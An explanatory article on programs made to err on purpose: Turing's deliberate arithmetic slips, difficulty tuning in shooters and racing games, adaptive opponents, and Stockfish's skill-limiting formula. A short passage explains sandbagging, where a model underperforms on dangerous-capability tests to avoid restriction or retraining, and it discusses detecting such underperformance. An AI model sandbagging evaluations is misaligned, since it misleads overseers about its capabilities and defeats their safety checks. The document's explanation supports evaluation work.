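# Programs built to make mistakes: game difficulty, humanlike chess engines, Turing test entries, and how to detect deliberate underperformance

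## What it means to make a machine err on purpose

Programmers sometimes make a program perform worse than it could, which is usually called artificial stupidity. Most people would soon tire of a chess program that never lost, and a conversation program that multiplied nine-digit numbers instantly would not pass for a person. The term covers slow reactions, typing mistakes, bad chess moves and wrong answers to sums, if they are intentional. The same behaviour now worries people who test AI systems, because a model that answered badly on purpose would look less capable than it is.

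The idea is nearly as old as the electronic computer. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a test he called the imitation game. In its usual form, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine, and has to say which is which. Turing considered the objection that machines cannot make mistakes, so the interrogator could unmask one by its "deadly accuracy" in arithmetic. He replied that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetic mistakes on purpose, "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator".

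The phrase "artificial stupidity" came into use later. *The Economist* used it as the title of a 1992 article about the program that won the first Loebner Prize, a Turing test contest, in 1991, partly by making deliberate typing errors. Lars Lidén applied it to computer games in a 2004 chapter on opponents that make intentional mistakes. People also use the phrase as a joke about software that is unintentionally bad.

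### Turing's wrong sum

Turing's paper may contain an example of his own trick. To show what an interrogator could ask, he printed a few sample questions and answers, without saying whether a person or a machine was answering. One question is to add 34957 to 70764. The answer, given after a pause of about 30 seconds, is 105621, but the correct sum is 105721.

Doing the addition by hand shows where it goes wrong. The tens column comes to 12 (5 + 6, plus 1 carried from the units), so 1 is carried to the hundreds column, where 9 + 7 + 1 makes 17. If that 1 is forgotten, the hundreds column comes to 16, and the third digit from the right is 6 instead of 7, while every other digit stays the same.

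The surviving evidence does not settle whether Turing meant the slip. The computer scientist Jeroen Fokker, in *The Chess Example in Turing’s Mind Paper is Really about Ambiguity*, takes it for a joke left for alert readers, since a missed carry is just the mistake a human calculator would make. IEEE Spectrum's *Turing’s Error* calls an accident unlikely in so brilliant a mathematician. That argument is weak, because brilliant mathematicians drop carries too, and elsewhere in the same paper Turing admits to calculating in "a hurried, slipshod fashion". A printer's error is also possible. Jack Copeland, who edited the paper for a 2004 collection, reports that the typescript has not survived. His notes query another word as a possible misprint but do not question the sum. The best reason to think Turing meant the slip is that the paper goes on to recommend exactly this kind of mistake.

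Even if Turing planted the error, it is unclear whether the imagined machine made it on purpose. Fokker reports a suggestion by Douglas Hofstadter, the author of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, that the machine may really have got the sum wrong because it was adding the way people add. The more common reading is that it had the correct total and typed something else, but it would print the same six digits in either case.

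A planted mistake also works only if somebody notices it. Mark Halpern went through the specimen questions one by one in *The Trouble with the Turing Test*, published in The New Atlantis. He dismissed the sum as useless for telling people from machines because either could do it in 30 seconds, but he did not mention that the answer is wrong.

Elsewhere in the paper Turing gave a more exact method for making a machine err. A differential analyser, a calculating machine that works with continuous quantities, does not give perfectly precise results. A digital computer could pass for one, he wrote, if it answered a request for the value of π by choosing at random among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.15, 0.55, 0.19 and 0.06. Then 45 answers in 100 would differ from 3.14, about three quarters of them by a single unit in the last place. This is a full recipe for calibrated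 error, since it sets both how often the machine errs and by how much. *Turing’s 1948 ‘Paper Chess Machine’ Test* (Łupkowski, 2019) quotes a 1952 BBC discussion in which Turing also allowed the machine to wait a little before answering and to make spelling mistakes.

Turing's first version of the game needed no tricks. His 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, describes an experiment with a "paper machine", a person who follows written rules with pencil and paper. A rather poor chess player plays against either another rather poor player or the paper machine, operated from a separate room. The first player may find it hard to tell which opponent it is. Turing said that he had done a less tidy version of this experiment. Łupkowski points out that a strong player acting as judge would have recognised the machine easily. Temtsin and Bartneck (2026), in *Turing's First Imitation Game*, count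 the freedom to make mistakes among the report's design ideas, and chess suits this idea because a player can make imperfect moves and still win. They also argue that weak players resemble a machine more closely than strong ones do, because they depend more on searching through moves and less on recognising familiar positions.

But the paper machine played badly because its rules were limited, not because anyone had weakened it. Turing got an even match by choosing weak human opponents, which stopped being possible once programs could beat every human player.

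### Who wants the mistakes

Game designers want an opponent that people can beat. The player usually knows about the handicap and has often picked it from a menu, so designers don't need to hide it, though absurd behavior weakens the illusion. Most importantly, the mistakes should come at the right rate and set the opponent back by about the right amount.

In the imitation game, the aim is for the judge to take the program for a person, so the kind of mistakes it makes matters as much as the number. People forget to carry and swap letters, but they rarely get a sum right except for one random digit in the middle.

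The remaining purpose is to hide an ability by deliberately scoring below it on an evaluation, which is called sandbagging or strategic underperformance. It succeeds if the tester takes the low score for a real limit. The word "sandbagging" comes from gambling and sport, where a golfer might play badly for a few months to earn a more generous handicap. An AI developer may restrict or retrain a model that does too well on a test of dangerous skills, which would give a model with aims of its own a reason to fail the test. A developer could also have reasons to make its model fail. Researchers have produced sandbagging in language models in experiments.

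All three purposes rely on an asymmetry that Turing noticed. He wrote that if a man tried to pass for a machine, slowness and inaccuracy in arithmetic would give him away at once. A good calculator can act like a bad one, but not the reverse. Cheating aside, a high score on a multiplication test is therefore strong evidence of being able to multiply, while a low score is much weaker evidence of being unable to.

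In the commentary printed beside Turing's paper in *Parsing the Turing Test* (2009), Kenneth Ford, Clark Glymour and Pat Hayes say they think the test is a poorly designed experiment because arithmetic would immediately reveal the human unless someone programmed the computer to be incompetent at it. They also mention press reports that some judges at the 1991 Loebner contest rated a woman as a machine because she typed long, well-written paragraphs at dictation speed without typing errors.

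### Three ways of producing a wrong answer

Suppose a program answers multiplication questions by the method children learn at school. When asked for 47 × 86, it works out 47 × 80 = 3760 and 47 × 6 = 282, adds them, and prints the correct answer, 4042. Now suppose its owner wants it to get some questions wrong.

One way to make a program err is to limit its time, search, information or speed so that it never finds the better answer. If the owner allows it only one partial product, it computes 3760, runs out of steps, and prints 3760. It never computes the right answer, 4042, so even a careful inspection of its memory would not find it. To get the right answer, one has to lift the limit and let the program finish. Resource limits also tend to leave easy questions unaffected, because a problem like 7 × 8 takes one step, which is within the limit.

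With added error, the owner lets the program run for its full time but disturbs its evaluation or its choice, or replaces a good answer with a worse one. The simplest version computes 4042, draws a random number, and in one case out of five changes a digit before printing. This version certainly computes the right answer, and anyone who could read the memory before the digit was changed would find it there.

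In a less clear-cut version, the owner puts the disturbance inside the calculation, for instance by making the program drop a carry now and then. In 47 × 6, the 7 × 6 gives 42, and the 4 should carry to the next column. Without it, the partial product is 242 instead of 282, and the program prints 4002. Here the program never computes the correct product, although it had everything it needed to do so. Anyone who wants the right answer has to look for the step where the calculation went wrong. Either method could have produced the error in Turing's sample sum, by subtracting 100 from the finished total or by dropping a carry.

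The third method is imitation. The owner collects the answers that a class of ten-year-olds gave to thousands of multiplication questions and has the program answer as such a child would. If most of the children wrote 4042 for 47 × 86, some wrote 4002 and a few wrote numbers that were further off, the program gives each of those answers about as often as the children did. The owner doesn't have to invent believable mistakes, because the children's answers already include them.

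An imitating program may or may not compute the right answer, depending on how it imitates. It can look up children's answers in a table without doing any multiplication, but the table is useless for a question that no child in the records answered. A more general program has to learn which questions children find hard and what mistakes they make. One efficient way to predict a dropped carry is to do the multiplication correctly and then leave out the carry. A program that had learned to do this would contain the correct method, and possibly the correct product, while another program could print the same answers with neither. Turing's recipe for π has the same ambiguity, since a machine can draw from five listed values without being able to calculate π.

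The distinction matters most to someone who suspects that a program could give better answers than it does. More time will undo a resource limit but won't correct a digit changed after the calculation. Searching the program's internal states may reveal an answer that was computed and then replaced, but not one that was never computed. An imitating program may give better answers if it is asked to imitate somebody more capable.

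### Measuring how much worse

Multiplication has right and wrong answers, and an error rate describes a weakened program fairly well. Games need a finer scale. The best known is the Elo rating, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, a number for playing strength in which the difference between two players predicts the score between them. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, A's expected score per game is

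E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. Take a player rated 1,800 against one rated 1,600. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, and 10^(−0.5) is about 0.316, so the stronger player expects 1/1.316, or 0.76. That is 76 points from 100 games.

The formula also shows how much a strong program must be weakened to give a person a fair game. A person rated 2,000 points below the program would expect to score about one point in 100,000 games. The formula is an extrapolation at that distance, but the person would clearly score almost nothing. For that person to score 40 per cent, a designer has to weaken the program until it is only about 70 points stronger.

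Two chess programs can have the same rating even though anyone who played both could tell them apart, because a rating measures results and not the kinds of mistakes a player makes. One program may play excellent chess for thirty moves and then give away its queen, while the other may choose slightly inferior moves all game.

Chess engines, the programs that analyse positions and choose moves, score moves in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. If the best move would leave a player half a pawn ahead, at +50, and the player instead makes a move that leaves them at −70, that move loses 120 centipawns. A blunder is a move that greatly lowers the player's chance of winning, though the threshold for "greatly" varies between studies. The same centipawn loss can change the chance of winning by very different amounts. Losing 120 centipawns from a level position may well lose the game, but a player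 who drops from +900 to +780 is still winning easily.

### Mistakes that nobody asked for

A deliberate error is a mistake that a program makes because its designer, its instructions or its own aims call for it, though it could have done better. Most of the wrong answers that computers give are not deliberate errors, either because the program could not have done better or because nothing called for the mistake.

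Turing distinguished "errors of functioning", in which a mechanical or electrical fault makes the machine depart from its design, from "errors of conclusion", in which the machine produces a false statement. A machine can make an error of conclusion while working perfectly. His example was a program that infers general rules from past cases, a method that is bound to give false results occasionally. A deliberate error is normally also an error of conclusion, because a program that prints 4002 on purpose is doing what it was designed to do. The absence of a fault therefore does not help show whether an error of conclusion was deliberate.

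A program could also arrive at 4002 in other ways. The programmer may have written the carrying rule wrongly. The program may be a language model that never learned to multiply two-digit numbers, so it has no better performance to hold back. Or the model may be able to multiply, but a badly worded question misled it. Its score then understates its ability, although nothing called for it to fail. Testers try to deal with such cases by elicitation, which is any procedure meant to bring out a model's best performance, such as giving clearer instructions or worked examples. If elicitation raises the score, the earlier score was not the model's limit, but that alone doesn't show that the earlier mistakes were deliberate.

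Resource limits can also make it hard to tell whether a program errs on purpose. A chess engine on a cheap phone looks at fewer positions per second than it would on a large computer, so it plays worse. An engine on the large computer with a cap on its search may play equally badly, move for move. Only the capped engine errs deliberately, and the evidence for that is in its settings and the reasons someone chose them.

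A machine built to make mistakes still makes unintended ones. Turing expected that a mechanical fault in his machine designed to get arithmetic wrong would probably show up as an unsuitable choice of mistake.

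## Setting the difficulty of action and racing games

A program that controls an enemy in a shooting game doesn't have to search for the player, because the game already stores everyone's exact position. In Quake III Arena, a 1999 shooter, the bots (computer-controlled players) receive information about their surroundings directly from the game as a set of variables, as van Waveren explains in *The Quake III Arena Bot* (2001). A bot that acted on this information instantly and aimed perfectly would hit the player as soon as it had a clear shot. Making such a bot deadly is easier than weakening it in a way that players enjoy.

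### What a designer can turn down

The reaction delay is the time from when an enemy could first see the player to its first shot. People need roughly 200 milliseconds to press a button when something appears on a screen, even when they have nothing to aim at, according to Blur Busters' *Input Lag and the Limits of Human Reflex, Part 1*. An enemy with a 200-millisecond delay is therefore still very quick.

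Designers can also narrow the enemy's field of view so that a player can approach from the side unnoticed. Liandri Archives, a fan wiki that describes its technical details as sketchy, gives figures for the bots of Unreal Tournament 2004. At the Novice level, a bot has a 30-degree field of view, moves at 60 per cent of full speed, turns less than 180 degrees per second and can aim up to 30 degrees off target. Four levels higher, at Adept, it has an 80-degree field of view, moves at full speed and turns nearly 270 degrees per second.

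Delays, narrow views and slow turning are resource limits, but bad aim is usually an added error, since the program has the player's exact position and shoots somewhere else. The simplest method is to fire each shot in a random direction inside a cone around the target. Valve Developer Community's *AI Metrics* lists these cones for the enemies of Half-Life 2. A pistol's cone is 5 degrees by default, but 12.5 degrees when fired by a "metrocop", one of the game's policemen.

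The lecture slides *AI in First-Person Shooter* describe another method, called a to-hit roll. The program calculates the chance of a hit from factors such as the enemy's skill, the range, and the target's size and speed. It then draws a random number to decide whether the shot hits. For a miss, it aims at a point outside the player's body but inside the player's field of view, so the player sees the shot go past.

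The to-hit roll lets the designer set the hit rate directly, whereas the same cone produces more hits at close range. The roll also makes the handicap easier to hide. A developer who worked on the action game Wheelman advises in Game Developer that when an enemy with an automatic weapon misses, the whole burst should miss, because players are much more likely to notice shots scattered all around them. A program can do that by rolling once per burst instead of once per bullet.

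The rate of fire and the number of attackers multiply the effect of all the other settings. Ocio Barriales, in *Using Your Combat AI Accuracy to Balance Difficulty*, warns that damage can spike unexpectedly when several enemies shoot at the player at once. In racing games the main setting is driving speed, but Loiacono (2011) also describes a part of the program that forces drivers to make mistakes at a realistic rate.

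Players normally see only a menu with a few difficulty levels, each of which can control many of these settings. In Quake III Arena, according to a manual by Mr Elusive (2000), each bot has one set of characteristics for level 1, another for level 4 and another for level 5. Levels 2 and 3 are interpolated between 1 and 4. If a characteristic were 0.2 at level 1 and 0.8 at level 4, a straight-line interpolation would make it 0.4 at level 2.

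### How delay and spread change the chance of a hit

Suppose a player runs from one wall to another and is in the open for 0.9 seconds, 10 metres from an enemy that fires five shots per second. To keep the geometry simple, treat the player as a disc 60 centimetres across and assume that the shots spread evenly over the cone's circular cross-section. A cone that is 5 degrees wide from edge to edge has a radius of 10 × tan 2.5°, or 0.437 metres, at that distance. The chance that a single shot hits is the area of the disc divided by the area of the circle:

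(0.30 / 0.437)² = 0.47

For a 12.5-degree cone, the radius is 1.095 metres and the chance falls to 0.075.

The reaction delay determines how many shots the enemy can fire. With no delay it fires five, at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 seconds. With a delay of 0.2 seconds it fires four, and with a delay of 0.6 seconds it fires two. If each of n shots hits with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

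| Reaction delay | Shots fired | Chance of a hit, 5-degree cone | Chance of a hit, 12.5-degree cone |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 96% | 32% |
| 0.2 seconds | 4 | 92% | 27% |
| 0.6 seconds | 2 | 72% | 14% |

Here the wider cone protects the player more than the longer delay does. But at 5 metres the 5-degree cone is narrower than the player, so every shot hits, and even the 12.5-degree cone gives each shot a 30 per cent chance of hitting. A delay works at any distance. An enemy with a 0.6-second delay never shoots at a player who can cross the gap in half a second. Players can learn to use this delay, whereas they benefit from the cone only by luck.

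The damage spikes come from several enemies firing at once. Three enemies with the wide cone and a delay of 0.2 seconds fire twelve shots between them, which raises the chance of at least one hit from 27 per cent for a single enemy to 61 per cent.

### Speed limits on learned players

Researchers also use the same limits when comparing a program with expert players, because a win that comes from clicking faster than any human can is not evidence that the program makes better decisions.

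Limiting a program's speed can make a contest fairer without making the program easier to beat. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II in 2019, could take at most 22 non-duplicate actions in a five-second window. That is 264 a minute, but a cap of this kind still allows short bursts at superhuman speed. Before a public match in 2018, OpenAI raised the reaction time of OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the battle game Dota 2, from 80 to 200 milliseconds. The company saw no evidence that this changed how the team played, and attributed the team's strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes.

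Gran Turismo Sophy, Sony's racing program, defeated some of the world's best Gran Turismo drivers in 2021, so Sony had to make it beatable as well as fair. When Sony added it to Gran Turismo 7 in 2023, players could choose beginner, intermediate or expert races, or race Sophy one on one in an identical car to see what it could do.

### Lidén's rules for intentional mistakes

A designer who has found the right hit rate must still decide when the misses should happen. Lars Lidén gave advice on this in talks and in his 2004 chapter on intentional mistakes. Laird and Jamin's University of Michigan lecture *Artificial Intelligence and Computer Games*, based partly on those talks, lists eleven rules with the reasons for them.

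Several of the rules give the player time to react. An enemy that sees the player should do something else before shooting, such as running for cover. Its first attack should miss, because sudden heavy damage from nowhere feels like cheating, while a near miss alerts the player and keeps the tension high. An enemy should also warn the player before it attacks, with a sound, a gesture or a shout, especially if it is behind the player. PC Gamer's *The magic behind Half-Life 2 is laid bare in Valve's code comments* (2016) reported a stricter version of this rule in Half-Life 2, where fast zombies do not jump at a player who is not looking at them.

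Lidén also wanted fights to feel more dangerous than they are. Enemies should have horrible aim, so that they can fire often enough to keep the player moving without doing much harm. The original Half-Life used cones as wide as 40 degrees, which in the example above would give each shot a 0.7 per cent chance of hitting. Because the player is usually one hero against an army, only a couple of enemies should attack at a time, as in a kung-fu film, while the others reload or change position. Enemies should attack hard until the player is close to death and then become easier to kill, so that the player feels they have accomplished something.

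Enemies should not cheat by knowing where the player or the ammunition is without seeing it, because players can detect this and find it unfair. They should also make mistakes, as people do, because an enemy that never steps on a trip mine or fumbles with its gun seems unnatural. Players learn to exploit an opponent's weaknesses, so designers should plan some, such as stopping before an attack or reacting slowly when attacked from behind. Finding an unplanned weakness reminds players that they are fighting a computer program.

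The two remaining rules are about what the player understands. Enemies should call out what they are doing ("flanking!"), because players often miss complicated behavior, which wastes the work that went into it. Enemies should also react to their own accidents. If a grenade bounces back and the enemy who threw it stands there until it explodes, the enemy looks dumb, but if the enemy looks frightened and shouts "Doh!", the accident becomes a feature of the game.

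These rules come from experience making games, and Laird and Jamin give no measurements to support them. The rules also conflict slightly, because an enemy that eases off when the player is nearly dead is using information it should not have, just like one that sees through walls. Laird and Jamin say elsewhere in the lecture that cheating is fine if the player can't detect it, which is probably the more accurate rule. Game AI Pro, a series of books for game programmers, uses "artificial stupidity" to mean an action that looks obviously wrong, which it treats as the one thing programmers must always avoid.

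### Changing the game while someone plays it

*Adaptive game AI with dynamic scripting* (Spronck, Ponsen and colleagues, 2006) describes some built-in problems with choosing a difficulty level from a menu. There are usually only three or four levels, and players have to pick one without being able to judge which suits their skill. The level also tends to change how strong the opponents are but not how they behave. Dynamic difficulty adjustment is meant to improve on this by measuring how well the player is doing and changing the game during play.

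Hunicke and Chapman, in *AI for Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment in Games*, describe a system called Hamlet, which they built on the Half-Life engine. It looks for players who are "flailing", meaning that they keep getting into situations where their health or ammunition is not enough for what they have to do next. It records the damage a player takes over time and treats it as a series of independent random amounts. Added together, such amounts approximately follow a normal distribution. If a player has health z and takes damage with mean μ and standard deviation σ per second, the chance of running out of health within t seconds is about

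P = 1 − Φ((z − μt) / (σ√t))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

Suppose a player has 45 points of health and has been losing an average of 3 points per second, with a standard deviation of 6. Over the next ten seconds, the expected loss is 30 points, with a standard deviation of about 19. The chance of losing more than 45 points is about 21 per cent. If the system leaves a health pack worth 15 points where the player will find it immediately, the chance of losing all their health drops to about 6 per cent.

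The assumption of independence is the weak point, because damage in shooting games comes in bursts, particularly when several enemies fire at once. A formula that doesn't account for this will tend to underestimate the danger just before a burst. Hunicke and Chapman expect the method to work best over short periods, and say that different games may need more complicated distributions.

When the estimated risk is too high, Hamlet can intervene in two ways. It can change things already in play, such as the accuracy of attacking enemies, which works quickly but may make their behavior look erratic. Or it can change things the player has not met yet, such as the health of the next enemies or the supplies they carry. The player is less likely to notice this, but the effect is harder to predict. Only some of these interventions make the opponent err. A health pack in the next room, for example,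 helps the player just as much without making the enemies less accurate.

Hunicke and Chapman planned to give each intervention a penalty score based on how often the player had died and how often the system had already helped. The designer would also choose an overall policy. One policy, Comfort Zone, aims to keep players at around half of their health, with occasional swings to a quarter or three quarters. Another, Discomfort Zone, is meant for experienced players and keeps them at 15 or 20 per cent most of the time. Hunicke and Chapman also planned to compare people playing with and without adjustment while wearing heart-rate monitors. The paper shows how such a system can work, but it includes no results from that comparison, so it doesn't show whether players like the system.

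### Catch-up rules in racing games

Racing games use a simple version of the same loop. The program measures how far each opponent is from the player, then slows down those in front and speeds up those behind. Developers call this rubber banding because the cars behave as if an elastic band connected them.

Jimenez, who helped develop the AI for Black Rock Studio's off-road racing game Pure, admits that rubber banding is very effective at keeping other racers close to the player. The objection is that it makes most of the race meaningless. Someone who drives well for three quarters of the race can lose through one mistake near the end, and someone who starts badly can still win. Players also notice when other drivers become impossibly fast or absurdly slow.

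The team first tried giving each opponent fixed skills on a scale from 0 to 1, with a range of 0.4 to 0.6 for normal difficulty. This was fair, but it was nearly always too hard or too easy, and people spent much of the race alone. The designers then wrote a "race script", a description of how an exciting race ought to develop, and the programmers turned it into moving targets. Every opponent aims for a point some distance ahead of or behind the player:

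| Group | Opponents | Target at the start | Target at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | 4 | 500 metres ahead | Level with the player |
| Middle | 4 | 250 metres ahead | 250 metres behind |
| Back | 4 | Level with the player | 500 metres behind |
| Close | 3 | Level with the player | Level with the player |

An opponent's skill rises or falls in proportion to its distance from its own target, up to a limit. Suppose that early in the race, a driver in the advanced group is 200 metres ahead of the player, but its target is 450 metres ahead. Pure makes that driver go faster, whereas rubber banding would slow it down. The player loses sight of the leaders, works through the middle group and catches up with the leaders towards the finish.

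The targets move only during the first 80 per cent of the race. After that, the limit on how far an opponent can exceed its initial skill shrinks to zero at the finishing line, so a late mistake by the player does less harm. Opponents can still slow down if the player has fallen behind. The chosen difficulty level also limits how much skills can change, so a player who races very badly still finishes in a bad position.

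Whether this is really an alternative to rubber banding is debatable. Jimenez says an early version was arguably rubber banding with variations, and that the team used another name because the term had a bad reputation. In the finished game, the opponents still drive better or worse depending on where the player is. According to MCV, Iain Gilfeather, the studio's lead gameplay programmer, told a conference that players want to feel that their opponents follow the same rules they do, and feel they are "only along for the ride" if they see those opponents adjusting. By that standard, Pure succeeds if players don't notice the adjustment. Jimenez says tests with players were important in finding problems, but doesn't say how many of them noticed it.

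Some games also need the player to be behind. In Split/Second, players wreck the cars in front of them by setting off explosions and other events along the track, which is no use to someone far ahead. Dave Mark makes this case in Game Developer's *Rubber banding as a design requirement*, but he also quotes a review that complains of opponents passing with ease even when the player has a much faster car and is driving superbly. The reviewer found the game quite easy most of the time, so the complaint was not really about losing.

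### Holding a learning opponent at the player's level

In Pure, a designer decided in advance what each change in skill would do. Keeping a game evenly matched is harder when the opponents learn, since they may keep improving until nobody can beat them. Spronck and colleagues worked on this problem using battles between teams of fighters and wizards in a simulated role-playing game.

Their learning method, dynamic scripting, starts from a collection of handwritten rules, each with a weight. Before a fight, the program draws some rules at random for each character, favoring those with high weights. Afterwards, it raises the weights of rules that contributed to success, lowers those of rules that contributed to failure, and adjusts the remaining weights to keep the total constant. Unchecked, this process keeps making the team stronger, so Spronck and colleagues tried three ways to limit its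 strength.

High-fitness penalising teaches a program to fight at a mediocre level by changing how it is rewarded. Each fight gets a fitness score between 0 and 1, and normally a higher score brings a higher reward. With this method, the reward peaks at a score of about 0.7 and is lower for higher scores. The peak moves up by 0.01 after the program loses and down by 0.01 after it wins, staying between 0.65 and 0.75.

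Weight clipping limits how large a rule's weight can become. The limit falls by 10 per cent each time the team wins and rises by 10 per cent each time it loses. When the limit is low, the best rules cannot become much more likely to be chosen than the others, so the team uses a wide mixture of rules, most of them not very good.

Top culling uses the same moving ceiling but lets weights grow past it, and the program may not choose a rule while that rule's weight is above the ceiling. A team that wins too often therefore loses access to its best rules and gets them back when it starts losing. The program can keep learning strong play while it plays weakly, and its list of weights shows which good rules it is leaving out.

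Spronck and colleagues ran 100 tests of each method against each of eight scripted tactics. Each test had 150 fights, and they counted only the last 100. The table gives the learning team's average number of wins, and they regarded anything from 45 to 55 as an even game.

| Opposing tactic | No limit | High-fitness penalising | Weight clipping | Top culling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive | 61.2 | 46.0 | 50.6 | 46.3 |
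| Disabling | 86.3 | 56.6 | 67.8 | 52.2 |
| Cursing | 56.2 | 42.8 | 48.4 | 46.4 |
| Defensive | 66.1 | 39.7 | 52.7 | 49.2 |
| Novice | 75.1 | 54.2 | 53.0 | 49.8 |
| Random team | 55.8 | 37.7 | 50.0 | 47.4 |
| Random agent | 58.8 | 44.0 | 51.8 | 48.8 |
| Consecutive | 51.1 | 34.4 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

Top culling produced an even game against all eight tactics, weight clipping against seven, and high-fitness penalising against only two. Weight clipping failed against the "disabling" tactic, which is so weak that even rules drawn with equal weights usually beat it. Clipping can't make the choice of rules worse than an equal-weight draw, but top culling can remove the good rules altogether.

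Even with an average of 50 wins, many matches could be lopsided. Top culling was also the most reliable method from one test to the next. Against the "novice" tactic, which imitates a beginner, its standard deviation was 3.4 wins, compared with 5.4 for weight clipping and 13.3 for high-fitness penalising. Top culling also worked in the commercial game Neverwinter Nights, where it lowered the learning team's average from 79.4 wins to 49.8 in ten tests.

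The method can also produce other results. When Spronck and colleagues made the ceiling fall by 30 per cent instead of 10 after a victory, the team won only 35 fights out of 100 against the novice tactic. A designer who wants beginners to win most fights could use that setting.

All of these opponents were scripts, though, and a human player learns, gets tired and may lose on purpose after working out that this weakens the enemies. Spronck and colleagues left tests with people for later work. They also recommended letting players switch the adjustment off, because some would feel that beating a game that forces an even contest is less of an achievement.

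## Weakening a chess or backgammon engine to a chosen rating

A game that adjusts itself to the player can ignore ratings, because it only has to keep the fights even. Chess players tend to want an opponent with a fixed rating, such as 1,600 for a player rated 1,600, and programmers have to turn that number into settings. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess engine far stronger than any human, do this in a few dozen lines of public code, so anyone can check how the engine produces its mistakes.

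### Depth and evaluation

An evaluation is a number that estimates how good a position is for one side. To choose a move, an engine tries its own moves, the opponent's replies, its answers to those, and so on. It evaluates the positions at the end and works backwards, assuming that both sides pick the best move available. Depth is the number of half-moves (single moves by one player) it looks ahead. The engine searches to depth 1, then depth 2, and so on until its time runs out, so it always has a provisional best move.

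A forced mate in five moves is nine half-moves long, so a complete search would find it at depth 9. Stockfish's search is far from complete. It drops most moves that look poor and searches checks and other important moves beyond the nominal depth. According to its developers, by depth 50 it considers about 1.5 moves at each half-move, although most positions offer 20 to 40.

### How Stockfish picks a worse move

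Stockfish has a setting named Skill Level, which runs from 0 to 20, with 20 as full strength. At any lower level, the engine works out the best continuation for at least four different first moves, instead of concentrating on one. When it has finished searching to depth 1 + level, it chooses among these candidates. At level 0 it therefore chooses after depth 1, and at level 10 after depth 11. For each candidate it calculates

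total = score + [weakness × (top score − score) + delta × random] / 128

where weakness = 120 − 2 × level, and random is a whole number from 0 to weakness − 1, drawn afresh for each candidate. Delta is the difference between the best and worst candidates' scores, up to a maximum of one pawn. The engine drops any fraction left by the division and plays the move with the highest total.

The first term in the brackets restores most of the points a bad move loses. At level 0 it restores 120/128 of the loss, so a move that is 160 points worse ends up only 10 points behind. The second term is random, and a 10-point lead is often too small to ensure that the better move is chosen.

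Delta scales the randomness to the position. If the four candidates lie within 20 points of one another, choosing the wrong one loses at most 20 points, by the engine's evaluation at that depth. By default, the engine also never plays a move ranked below fourth. Large mistakes therefore happen mainly in positions with fewer than four good moves. In many of these positions the right move is obvious to a person, which is one reason people complain that the engine's errors look inhuman.

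At level 3, the engine chooses a move after searching to depth 4, keeps searching for as long as the clock allows, and then plays the move it chose earlier. Giving it more time would not improve the move, even though choosing early looks like a resource limit. Anyone who could read the engine's memory at the end of the search would usually find a stronger move there.

The formula also requires the candidate moves to be in order of score. Macůrek (2026), in *Fix crash with UCI_LimitStrength and tablebases at the root*, traced a crash to moves that were out of order. Stockfish reorders the moves when it uses tablebases (databases of perfectly solved endgames), which could make delta negative. The calculation then overflowed and left the engine with no move to play. The crash affected only weakened versions of the engine, since Stockfish skips the routine at full strength.

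### Working out the odds

rshogi-core, a program library for shogi (Japanese chess), contains a port of the routine with a test that shows one draw of the lottery. Four moves have scores of 300, 50, 0 and −50, the level is 0, and delta is 100. The best move draws 0 and the other three each draw 119. The best move's total is then 300, while the others reach 377, 374 and 371, so the program plays a move that is 250 points worse than its best.

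That draw is an extreme one. To find out how often such a mistake happens, suppose there are only two legal moves, 250 points apart, and delta is again 100. At level 0 the first term returns 234.4 of the 250 points, which leaves the worse move 15.6 points behind. Each unit of the random number is worth 100/128, or 0.78 points, so the worse move wins if its random number is at least 20 higher than the other. There are 120 × 120 = 14,400 equally likely pairs of numbers, and 5,050 of them meet this condition, which is 35 per cent. (Dropping fractions adds a few more pairs without changing the rounded figure.)

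At level 10, the worse move is 54.7 points behind, so its random number must exceed the better move's by at least 70. The numbers only go up to 99, so this happens about 4.7 per cent of the time. At level 15, the difference would have to be 95, but the highest number is 89, so the worse move is never chosen.

The shogi port caps delta at 100 of its own units. Stockfish caps it at the value of a pawn in its internal units, which are not the centipawns it displays. A displayed score of 100 centipawns now means a 50 per cent chance of beating an equal opponent, according to the release notes for Stockfish 16. The odds in the example depend almost entirely on the ratio between the gap and the cap, so they hold for Stockfish if "250 points" means two and a half times its internal pawn.

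| Level | Chooses after depth | Weakness | Chance of the worse move, 2.5 pawns apart | Costliest possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 120 | 35% | 14.9 pawns |
| 5 | 6 | 110 | 18% | 6.1 pawns |
| 10 | 11 | 100 | 4.7% | 3.5 pawns |
| 15 | 16 | 90 | Never | 2.3 pawns |
| 19 | 20 | 82 | Never | 1.8 pawns |

The last column comes from the same formula, with the random number set to 0 for the best move and to its highest possible value for the worse move. A queen is worth about nine pawns, so the engine can choose a move that its search shows will lose a queen at level 0, but not at level 5. Each level can also make mistakes that its search misses, because it chooses a move before searching deeper.

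The more candidate moves the engine considers, the more alternatives it has to the best one. Suppose the opponent has just captured a knight and the engine has four candidates. One recaptures, and the other three each leave the engine three pawns worse off. It fails to recapture about 55 per cent of the time at level 0 and about 4 per cent of the time at level 10.

### From a requested rating to a level

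Few players know what level 4 means, so Stockfish also accepts a rating between 1,320 and 3,190 through a setting named UCI_Elo. (UCI, the Universal Chess Interface, is the text protocol through which chess programs control engines.) Stockfish's code turns the requested rating into a level with a cubic formula:

e = (rating − 1320) / 1870

level = 37.2473e³ − 40.8525e² + 22.2943e − 0.311438

For a rating of 2,000, e is 0.364 and the level is 4.18. Weakness is then 111.6, and the engine chooses its move after depth 5. A rating of 1,500 gives level 1.5, while 2,500 gives 6.8 and 2,900 gives 11.8. More than half of the levels on the 0 to 20 scale therefore correspond to ratings above 2,500.

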